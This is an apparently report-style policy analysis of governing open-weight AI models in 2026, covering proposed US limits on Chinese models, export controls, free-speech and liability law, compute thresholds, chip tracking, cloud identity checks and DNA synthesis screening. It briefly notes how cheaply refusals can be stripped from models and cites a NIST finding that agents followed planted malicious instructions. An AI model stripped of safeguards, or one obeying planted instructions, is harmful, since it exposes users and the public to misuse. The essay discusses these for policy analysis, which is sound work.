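### The American debate after Kimi K3

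On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot AI launched the hosted version of Kimi K3, the news site Axios reported that the Trump administration was again considering restrictions on Chinese models. Most of the options dated from the previous year. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Axios report, describes a proposed executive order under which American companies could host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for incidents. The Commerce Department had also circulated a draft rule based on its powers over technology supply chains. None of these plans went ahead, because some officials feared that overregulation would hold back AI. Several of those officials have since left.

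ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office had discussed publishing warnings about Chinese laboratories. Officials were also considering limits on what government agencies may buy. A warning or a purchasing rule would discourage companies without a ban. One reason to prefer this approach, according to Uko's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026), is that an outright ban on downloadable weights could be nearly impossible to enforce.

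Another option was the Entity List, on which the Commerce Department names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. Listing the Chinese laboratories probably would not block American access to their models, as news reports said it effectively would, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, and downloading a public file sends the company nothing. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, and anyone can still download its GLM-5.3 model. A listing might lead cautious cloud companies to drop a model, but it would not affect people using the model at home.

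Anthropic and NVIDIA both oppose a blanket ban on open-weight models. In a statement on Anthropic's website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that banning American businesses from using open weights would not affect the people he worries about, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He adds that the ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. He wants safety tests, action on distillation and restrictions on chip sales to China. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, holds that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, and that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier.

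Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with open-weight models and NVIDIA sells the chips that run them. They disagree most about who benefits from wide access. NVIDIA signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July that Microsoft published. The letter likens open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Amodei accepts much of it but rejects the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and treatments take years.

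Nearly 200 American start-ups also opposed restrictions, warning that losing cheap models would raise their costs and strengthen the large closed companies, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of trying to use the government to remove their open-source competitors. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

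A better argument for restricting business use than the one Amodei rejects is the risk to the business itself. TechRepublic cites a NIST evaluation in which agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than American reference models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. A company that gives such an agent access to customer records puts its customers at risk, regardless of what criminals do with their own copies of the model. But the finding applies only to the versions NIST tested, and it is a stronger reason for a security standard covering all models than for a ban based on country of origin.

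Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese laboratory on the Entity List over distillation. Companies were acting on their own, and Anthropic, for instance, changed its service to make its models' reasoning harder to extract. In November the administration was considering a milder measure, requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support, according to the Reuters report carried in ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials had still not punished any Chinese AI company over distillation.

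Two days later, on 20 November, the House committees published their findings. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, whose coding tool Cursor includes a model based on Kimi. They concluded that Chinese open-weight models are widely used in the American economy but often hard to track. Their first recommendations were to build an American alternative and find out which models companies are running. The government has had trouble identifying the models used in its own offices. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations.

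### What export controls can reach

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to further safeguards.

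The order was easy to enforce but much harder to sustain. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the day after the order arrived and promoted it as a model any business could run on its own hardware. Customers who had lost access to Anthropic's models could turn to one that no government could switch off. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to this alternative, arguing that the restriction was difficult to maintain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

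American export law generally excludes technology that is already public, and the Biden administration kept that principle in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have controlled the export of certain closed models' weights, but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes, it broadly excluded weights that a developer publishes. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

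Under the exclusion, a developer abroad who trained an advanced model on American chips would have faced controls on the weights if it kept them private, but none if it made them available to everyone, including the countries the rule targeted. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warns that this gave countries other than America's closest allies an incentive to move to open-source development. Some of the pressure for controls came from the worry that China would misuse American open models, which Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* identifies as one side of the debate.

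Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place where only a few people or organisations handle something scarce. An unpublished model qualifies, because its developer holds the only copies, and so does a hosted service. The chips needed to train and run large models are another chokepoint, and in November BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued a rule on foreign access to them through remote data centres. A 20 GB file that thousands of people already have is not scarce, and they can send it to anyone without going through an export official.

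These controls also fit Chinese weights poorly, because they govern exports from the United States and Kimi K3 came from China. China's government is better placed to stop the next such release, and it has started to prepare. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Chinese companies could therefore keep selling hosted models abroad but would need permission to transfer some of the technology.

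The think tank CNAS (2026) saw the draft as a possible shift in China's long support for open weights. The shift may be small, because the ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports and exempted technology that is already public, so the weights of existing models would stay available. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a tiered system in which Chinese developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China. They add that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights, and that Beijing's support for open weights exploits this. If China adopts the tiers, the strongest limit on which models reach American home computers may be the Chinese government's decisions, made for its own reasons.

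### Whether weights are speech

A US law that required a licence to publish weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In a similar case in the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department refused to let him publish an encryption program he had written. A federal district court held that the program's source code was speech and that the export restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a ban imposed before publication).

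Unlike source code, however, a file of several billion numbers is not something people can read. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare takes the contrary view that language models have a claim to the strongest protection because they are made from human expression and model it. A restriction would then survive only if it served a compelling public interest by the narrowest available means. The essay concedes that this is contestable. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, arguing that a chatbot's opinions are not messages from one person to another but that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional.

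A case about DVDs suggests how a court might treat limits on publishing weights. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the hacker magazine *2600* from posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked copy-protected films. The court accepted that the program was speech, but applied a less demanding test because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Weights resemble DeCSS in this respect, because people want them for what they do. The ruling did little to suppress the program. People printed its code on T-shirts, and copies were easy to find.

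In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed period, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the law did not protect the film. Similar rules for weights would require a regulator to test a model quickly and defend its findings before a judge. They would slow a ban on a harmless model but would not greatly hinder a ban on one that had clearly failed a test for biological weapons.

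The free-speech question matters more for some measures than for others. Hugging Face is a private company and may remove whatever it likes. But if officials force it to remove a model by threatening it, the question arises again, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that a government may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on its behalf. A rule against using a Chinese model for customer service restricts a business practice more than anyone's expression, so it would be easier to defend.

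Import restrictions could also face a legal challenge, because the emergency law behind the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers exempts "informational materials". In 2020, two federal courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. The makers and users of Chinese models would probably make the same argument.

### Who is liable

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from most civil claims over what their users upload. It doesn't cover copyright or federal crimes, and it is unclear whether a court would treat a file of weights like an ordinary post. Victims would also have to show that the host was responsible for what a stranger did with the model. The Supreme Court made this difficult in 2023, when it held that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the attackers' organisation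 use a service open to everyone. In the EU, a host can become liable if it knows about illegal content and fails to remove it promptly, but this seldom applies to altered models because they are usually legal.

The proposed executive order on hosting would have made cloud companies that run Chinese models pay for any resulting security incidents. A company that earns a small margin on a cheap model would probably stop offering it under those terms, so the order could have worked much like a ban. It would have most affected careful customers such as Airbnb, which told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers.

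People who modify a model have few specific duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used for the original training. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, that threshold is equivalent to training on 10 trillion tokens, whereas removing the model's refusals might take 10 million, a million times fewer. The threshold spares small businesses a lot of paperwork, but it also exempts almost everyone who removes safeguards. These people are also outside the three American state laws, which cover only developers who use more than 10^26 FLOP.

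General criminal law requires more than carelessness. In the United States, it is a federal crime to distribute instructions for a weapon of mass destruction if the distributor intends them to be used for violence or knows that the recipient is planning it. Someone who publicly posts an altered model with a note about creative writing would be hard to convict under that rule.

Lawmakers could instead ban the altered model. A bill that the British government introduced in February 2025 would make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children, punishable by up to five years in prison. Such an offence covers private copies on home computers, which few other measures do. It is defensible because these tools have no lawful purpose. Banning possession of general models with their refusals removed would be harder to justify, because they have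 many lawful uses and the ban would criminalise users such as novelists and security researchers.

### Whether restriction is worth the trouble

Supporters of removing models from the main sites and clouds can accept that copies will survive, because they argue that most people don't look very hard. An altered model on Hugging Face takes a few clicks to install, whereas a torrent user must know that the model exists, find a working link and trust a stranger's file. This is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts removal as a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers. Removal also works against businesses, which have lawyers and cannot easily run their services on pirated software.

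Opponents reply that a clinic, start-up or university laboratory will give up a useful model when the law requires it, but a criminal will keep a copy. The House committees describe attacks on several South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the intruder reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule barring American companies from using DeepSeek would hardly have affected the intruder.

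Much of this dispute depends on the size of the model. Almost every user of Kimi K3 depends on a host, so if the large cloud companies refused, an attacker would have to find a smaller or foreign provider. To run a 32-billion-parameter model, an attacker needs only the file and a gaming PC. Taking such a model off the main sites would deter some casual users, but only until they found a copy. Removing a newly altered model within hours can keep it from spreading to people who would never search for it, while removing it a month later mostly inconveniences newcomers.

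The table applies the three tests of enforcement to each measure.

| Measure | Can anyone detect a breach? | Can they trace it? | Can they stop or punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting sites | Labelled copies, yes; renamed ones, often not | To an account, which may be anonymous | They can delete that copy |
| Liability for cloud companies that run a model | Usually, by checking what the company offers | Yes | Yes |
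| Ban on business use, or a duty to disclose it | Mostly through audits and whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, with fines |
| Export control on a hosted model | Yes | Yes | Yes, as in June 2026 |
| Export control on published weights | Not once copies are circulating | Rarely | Only against the original publisher |
| Liability for publishing an altered model | If the page is public | Sometimes | After the fact, if the law covers it |
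| Ban on possessing a model | Only by searching a computer | Yes, once police have the machine | Yes |

Measures that depend on a known company pass most of the tests, but few of those companies are the users safeguards are meant to restrain. Only a ban on possession applies directly to home users, and police would need some other reason to search a computer before they could enforce it.

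## Controls on chips, cloud computing and large training runs

Governments cannot recall a published model, because anyone can copy its weights. They have instead tried to control the chips that developers need to train new models, since chips have to come from a factory. These controls can hold back a company that needs ten thousand chips for a month, but they do very little to stop a person from retraining a model that runs at home, because one chip for an afternoon is enough.

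### Why large training runs are easy to control

Very few companies can supply the chips for training a leading model. NVIDIA designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. A government with influence over any of these companies can affect which countries get the chips, and the United States has used its influence to restrict China's supply since 2022. Large users are also hard to hide, because 100,000 chips draw more than 100 megawatts of electricity.

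Legislators can also measure computation before a model exists, when nobody can test its abilities. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) describe two ways to estimate it. The first multiplies the number of chips by the running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. The second uses the model's design, and for most language models it gives the usual rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × training tokens.

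The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training on it takes about four more operations, two to pass the error back through the layers and two to calculate the weight's gradient.

### The arithmetic of a small job

Suppose someone fine-tunes a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels:

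6 × 32 billion × 10 million ≈ 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP

A top gaming card can perform about 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly half its theoretical 16-bit peak. At that rate, the ten-million-token job would take about 5 hours and 20 minutes. LoRA skips the gradients of the frozen weights, which saves up to a third of the work, but recomputing intermediate results to save memory cancels out the saving. Ten million tokens is also a generous allowance for removing refusals. The Financial Times and Alice removed them from one model in under ten minutes on a laptop.

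The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP, is about five million times the computation in this job, and the American states' threshold is about fifty million times. The table compares how long each amount would take on one gaming card and on 10,000 data-centre chips, assuming each chip does four times as much useful work as the card.

| Amount of computation | FLOP | One gaming card | 10,000 data-centre chips |
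|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 32 billion parameters on 10 million tokens | 1.9 × 10^18 | 5 hours | Half a second |
| Training the same model on 30 trillion tokens | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1,800 years | 17 days |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 3,200 years | 29 days |
| American state threshold | 10^26 | 32,000 years | 10 months |

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. A limit of 10^18 FLOP would cover this job, but also every student project and customer-service chatbot of the same size. Regulators would receive many reports from people who had done nothing dangerous, while the person they wanted to find would not file one. They also could not determine the job's purpose from the amount of computation, because the purpose depends on what is in the 10 million tokens.

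### When a modifier takes on a provider's duties

The EU's threshold for people who modify a model is one third of the original training computation. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that this is only an indicative criterion. The legal test is still whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

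Someone who modifies a model often cannot know how much computation the original developer used. For those cases, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* gives substitute thresholds of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. Someone modifying a 32-billion-parameter model without systemic risk would reach the threshold after about 170 billion tokens, compared with 10 trillion if they knew that the developer had used 30 trillion. The rule is therefore much stricter for anyone modifying a model whose developer has not disclosed its training compute.

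The rule applies to a company that trains a published model so much further that it comes close to making a new one. The Commission expects few current modifications to qualify, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company whose modification does qualify has duties only for the modification, not for the original model.

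Removing refusals takes far less compute than the rule's threshold, which is one-third of the compute used to train the original model, and so do much bigger jobs. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5-32B, it used about 800,000 worked examples. If these averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, the training took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Alibaba reports training the original model on 18 trillion tokens, which puts the threshold about 750 times higher.

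It is unclear whether the Commission could still act against such a change. Technology's Legal Edge reads the guidelines as calling for a case-by-case assessment, with the one-third figure as a presumption. An official could then argue that stripping the safeguards from a model with systemic risk had significantly changed that risk, however little computing it took. The European Commission's answers to common questions leave less room for this argument. They say that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" the computing used exceeds the one-third threshold. Even if the argument succeeded, it would apply only to someone who supplies the altered model to others in the EU, because a person who keeps it at home has not placed anything on the market.

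### Gaming cards under the export rules

American export rules cover some consumer hardware. They rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China even if its maker sells it for games. Below that level, the rules do not cover chips that the maker did not design or market for data centres. Based on NVIDIA's specifications, the RTX 5090 scores about 6,700 and the RTX 5080 about 3,600.

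NVIDIA has twice redesigned its top consumer card to comply with US export limits. The first redesign, the RTX 5090D, kept the full 32 GB of memory, but NVIDIA cut its speed on AI work to just under the limit. In 2025 the US government added a limit on memory bandwidth, which the card exceeded. Wccftech's *GeForce RTX 5090D Is Reportedly Getting Banned In China In Q2* gives that limit as 1,400 GB a second. NVIDIA replaced the card with the RTX 5090D V2, which has a narrower connection to memory and 24 GB instead of 32 (Peddie, 2026, *Second best not good enough says China*).

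China then stopped granting import permits for the replacement, the RTX 5090D V2, on 15 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports*. The article adds that Chinese AI companies had been buying the card because they could not get data-centre chips. Asia Times reports that the RTX 5080 remains outside the American controls and on sale in China. At 16 GB, it has too little memory for a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, but it can fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens in about three hours, at half the speed of the larger card.

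In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for data-centre chips. The Bureau now reviews exports to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chips score below 21,000 TPP and have less than 6,500 GB a second of memory bandwidth, as NVIDIA's H200 does. The RTX 5090 is well under both limits. But the exporter must have an independent American laboratory test each shipment and show that the receiving facility screens its remote users. These requirements are reasonable for a data centre but make very little sense for a shop that sells cards to gamers.

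Smugglers have weakened these rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The smuggled goods include gaming cards. *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named* (Connor, 2026) reports that American prosecutors have accused the head of a Californian technology company of using false paperwork to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million.

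Since about the beginning of October, at least one American retailer, Micro Center, has asked people buying an RTX 5090 for identification, a signed declaration that they will not export the card, and where they will use it, according to WinFuture's *US-Irrsinn* (2026). Federal law does not appear to require the declaration, but asking for one follows government guidance on preventing diversion, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026).

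This is the closest thing the United States has to a register of home AI hardware, but it covers only new purchases of one card at one chain. It leaves out second-hand sales and cards bought in earlier years. Buyers promise not to send the card abroad, but they make no promise about what they will run on it.

### Location checks and other controls inside the chip

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would extend control past the point of sale. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go to, or move within, a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion.

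An earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several acceptable mechanisms. Some are ordinary paperwork and visits, such as periodic audits at the customer's site or certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips. Another is a location ping. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal outruns light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

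distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the server. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. A chip in Shenzhen therefore cannot reply to a server in Singapore, about 2,600 km away, within 10 milliseconds.

It is not settled whether the final law would cover consumer cards. The 2025 Senate bill took its list of covered products from the export-control categories that include the RTX 5090, so it probably covered top gaming cards. Either way, the House text requires the mechanism only for chips that go abroad. A card sold within the United States would not need it, although NVIDIA might find it simpler to build the same chip for everyone.

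The bill has moved slowly. A House committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over alleged diversion of NVIDIA chips. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) connects the two events. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that by mid-November Congress was negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones, so a smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence.

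The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says that representatives of NVIDIA, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to questions about it. NVIDIA already offers customers an optional location service, which supports Foster's account.

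Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that American and allied customers would use the same chips, so a hacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where sensitive government and military systems are or, worse, use it to disrupt or disable the chips. The Senate bill orders a study of ways to change how a diverted chip functions. If that led to a remote off switch, the switch would be an attractive target for hackers.

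An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner responds to privacy concerns by arguing that a timing check can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data. That is a good answer for a ping, which reveals little more than a rough distance, but it does not address the fear of an off switch. It also would not apply to a control meant to stop people removing safeguards, because such a control would require information about what the chip was computing. Knowing a gaming PC's location would not help, since the PC is usually where the seller expected it to be.

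NVIDIA has tried to restrict one use of its gaming cards before. In February 2021 it launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that halved the card's speed when it detected mining for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks NVIDIA accidentally published a driver that switched the limiter off, and by May 2022 free software could defeat it on the whole generation of cards. Ethereum mining was also easier to detect than fine-tuning, because it repeats one distinctive calculation. Fine-tuning consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which the same cards also perform when they run a chatbot or sharpen the picture in a game. A limiter that slowed fine-tuning would slow these other uses as well, and a card without a network connection would never receive an update to fix a broken limiter.

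### Identity checks on cloud customers

A cloud company can check its customers and refuse a job, but for years American export rules gave it little reason to. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy.

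The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or the other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers. A data centre that was already providing this much computing must get a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports.

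"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The firm adds that linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting one customer's work between buildings. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which puts the new threshold at about 760 chips. At the speed assumed in the table, that many chips would need a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and about six seconds to do the fine-tuning job. The rule is well suited to controlling advanced training runs, but it does not cover the rental of a single chip.

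*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has set its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips has reached $2.8 million.

Congress may go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau license and penalise remote use of controlled chips directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and it was still moving through Congress at the end of July (Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). The bill covers access "by a foreign person" (quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), so it would not apply to an American who rents a card from an American company to strip a model's safeguards. *Remote Access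 Security Act (RASA)*, by IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that the Senate version also defines cloud services too narrowly.

General identity checks would address the problem more directly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under which American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would check customers' identities, much as banks do. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, the proposal was mainly about foreign customers and the training of large models. The rule seems never to have taken effect. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* still argued for such a scheme after the House vote of January 2026, and noted that both the Trump and Biden administrations had proposed one.

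Knowing a customer's name can help police find out who made an altered model after a crime, but it is much less useful for preventing one. A cloud company that rents out a bare machine can see how many chips the customer uses, for how long, and how much data goes in and out, so a five-hour job on one chip looks like thousands of others that day. To learn more, the company would have to read the customer's files, which a hospital or law firm would not accept, and some data-centre chips can now encrypt a job so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Someone with bad intentions will avoid fine-tuning services, which receive the training examples, and instead rent a bare machine or use a marketplace where private owners rent out their gaming PCs.

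Even these modest checks are impossible on a machine the user owns. SoftwareSeni's *The AI Overwatch Act and Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a software company's advice to customers, presents this as a reason to buy hardware, because export controls apply to the purchase and after that the buyer has no provider whose legal troubles could interrupt the work. A strict identity rule for rentals might therefore persuade some people to do the job more slowly at home, losing a few hours for a model of 32 billion parameters or fewer.

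### Who trains the next open-weight model

Controls on computing still affect home users indirectly, by influencing which models developers can train and publish. If Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, with its 104 billion active parameters, on 30 trillion tokens, the run took about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 54 days on 10,000 data-centre chips. With 760 chips it would have taken almost two years, by which time the model would have been outdated. A shortage of chips can delay such a model or force its developer to train a weaker one. The small models that people run at home would then be later or weaker too, since many are trained on the outputs of larger ones.

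The delay in open-weight releases is a by-product of the American rules, which are meant to keep China from training advanced models and apply equally to Chinese companies that never publish any weights. The rules don't limit American or European developers who buy the same chips and publish the weights of the models they train. They might even encourage open weights, because a company without enough chips to serve its own customers has a good reason to publish its model and let others run it.

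Efficiency gains weaken these controls. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate it falls by a factor of ten in 27 months, so a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in early 2029, and a threshold fixed at 10^25 would no longer cover it. The training run would then take 38 days on 760 chips. Distillation takes even less computation, as DeepSeek's work on Qwen showed, and depends more on access to a strong model than on chips.

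Supporters of chip controls can reply that better methods help everyone, so a developer with ten times as many chips can use the same improvements to train a stronger model and stay ahead. This is a fair defence of the controls as a way of keeping a rival country behind. It is much weaker for home computers, where the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Once training a model to that level is cheap enough, it makes little difference that somebody else has a better one. Chip controls can delay that point, perhaps by a year or two, depending on how much smuggling and foreign rental they fail to stop.

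They also limit how many copies of a model one person can run. A single long attempt to break into a network could keep a home machine busy for days, so an attacker running a thousand attempts at once would need about a thousand gaming cards. Most people would have to rent them, and a cloud company can notice an order of that size.

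## Measures that act where harm is done

A person can retrain a model at home in an afternoon without anyone noticing, but most serious harms require a further step outside their computer. Someone who wants to make a virus has to obtain genetic material. A hacker has to get into someone else's computer, and a teenager who makes a sexual image of a classmate usually sends it to others. At that point a supplier, a software maker or a victim may notice.

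Measures that act where harm is done work the same way whether the offender altered an open-weight model, tricked a hosted one or used no AI at all. But each kind of harm needs its own measure, and those who pay for it, such as DNA synthesis companies and browser makers, had no say in the model's release.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists who need a piece of DNA usually send its sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. A language model can supply instructions but not the molecule. For this reason, Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the key chokepoint for stopping misuse. A company that screens orders compares each sequence with a database of those from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If it finds a match, it can ask what the customer needs the material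 for, refuse the order or report it.

The United States tightened its rules on synthetic DNA and RNA on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy them from approved suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of a sequence. The suppliers must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The previous rules relied mainly on suppliers' own declarations. NIST will now set standards and verify the screening software, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes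 full effect in October 2027.

It does not cover anyone who pays with private money. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, and neither does a person working alone at home. Many suppliers will probably screen all their orders because running two systems is inconvenient, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen any.

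Congress could close this gap by passing the U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January. The bill would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). AI companies give up very little by supporting a duty that falls on another industry. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too, and they have a commercial reason, since companies that screen have to compete with others that skip the expense.

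Europe has no binding rule on DNA synthesis screening yet. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would require screening by every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. Health ministers held their first policy debate on it only in June 2026 (Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*). Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024, and in August 2026 ministers were considering a law (The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026)).

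### How much screening catches

The best-known figure for screening coverage dates from 2017, when the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen, estimated that its members had 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. Small companies are less likely to screen than large ones, so the share of companies that screen is probably lower than the share of capacity. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal that by 2030 more than 80% of companies will screen both orders and customers, and 90% of them will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

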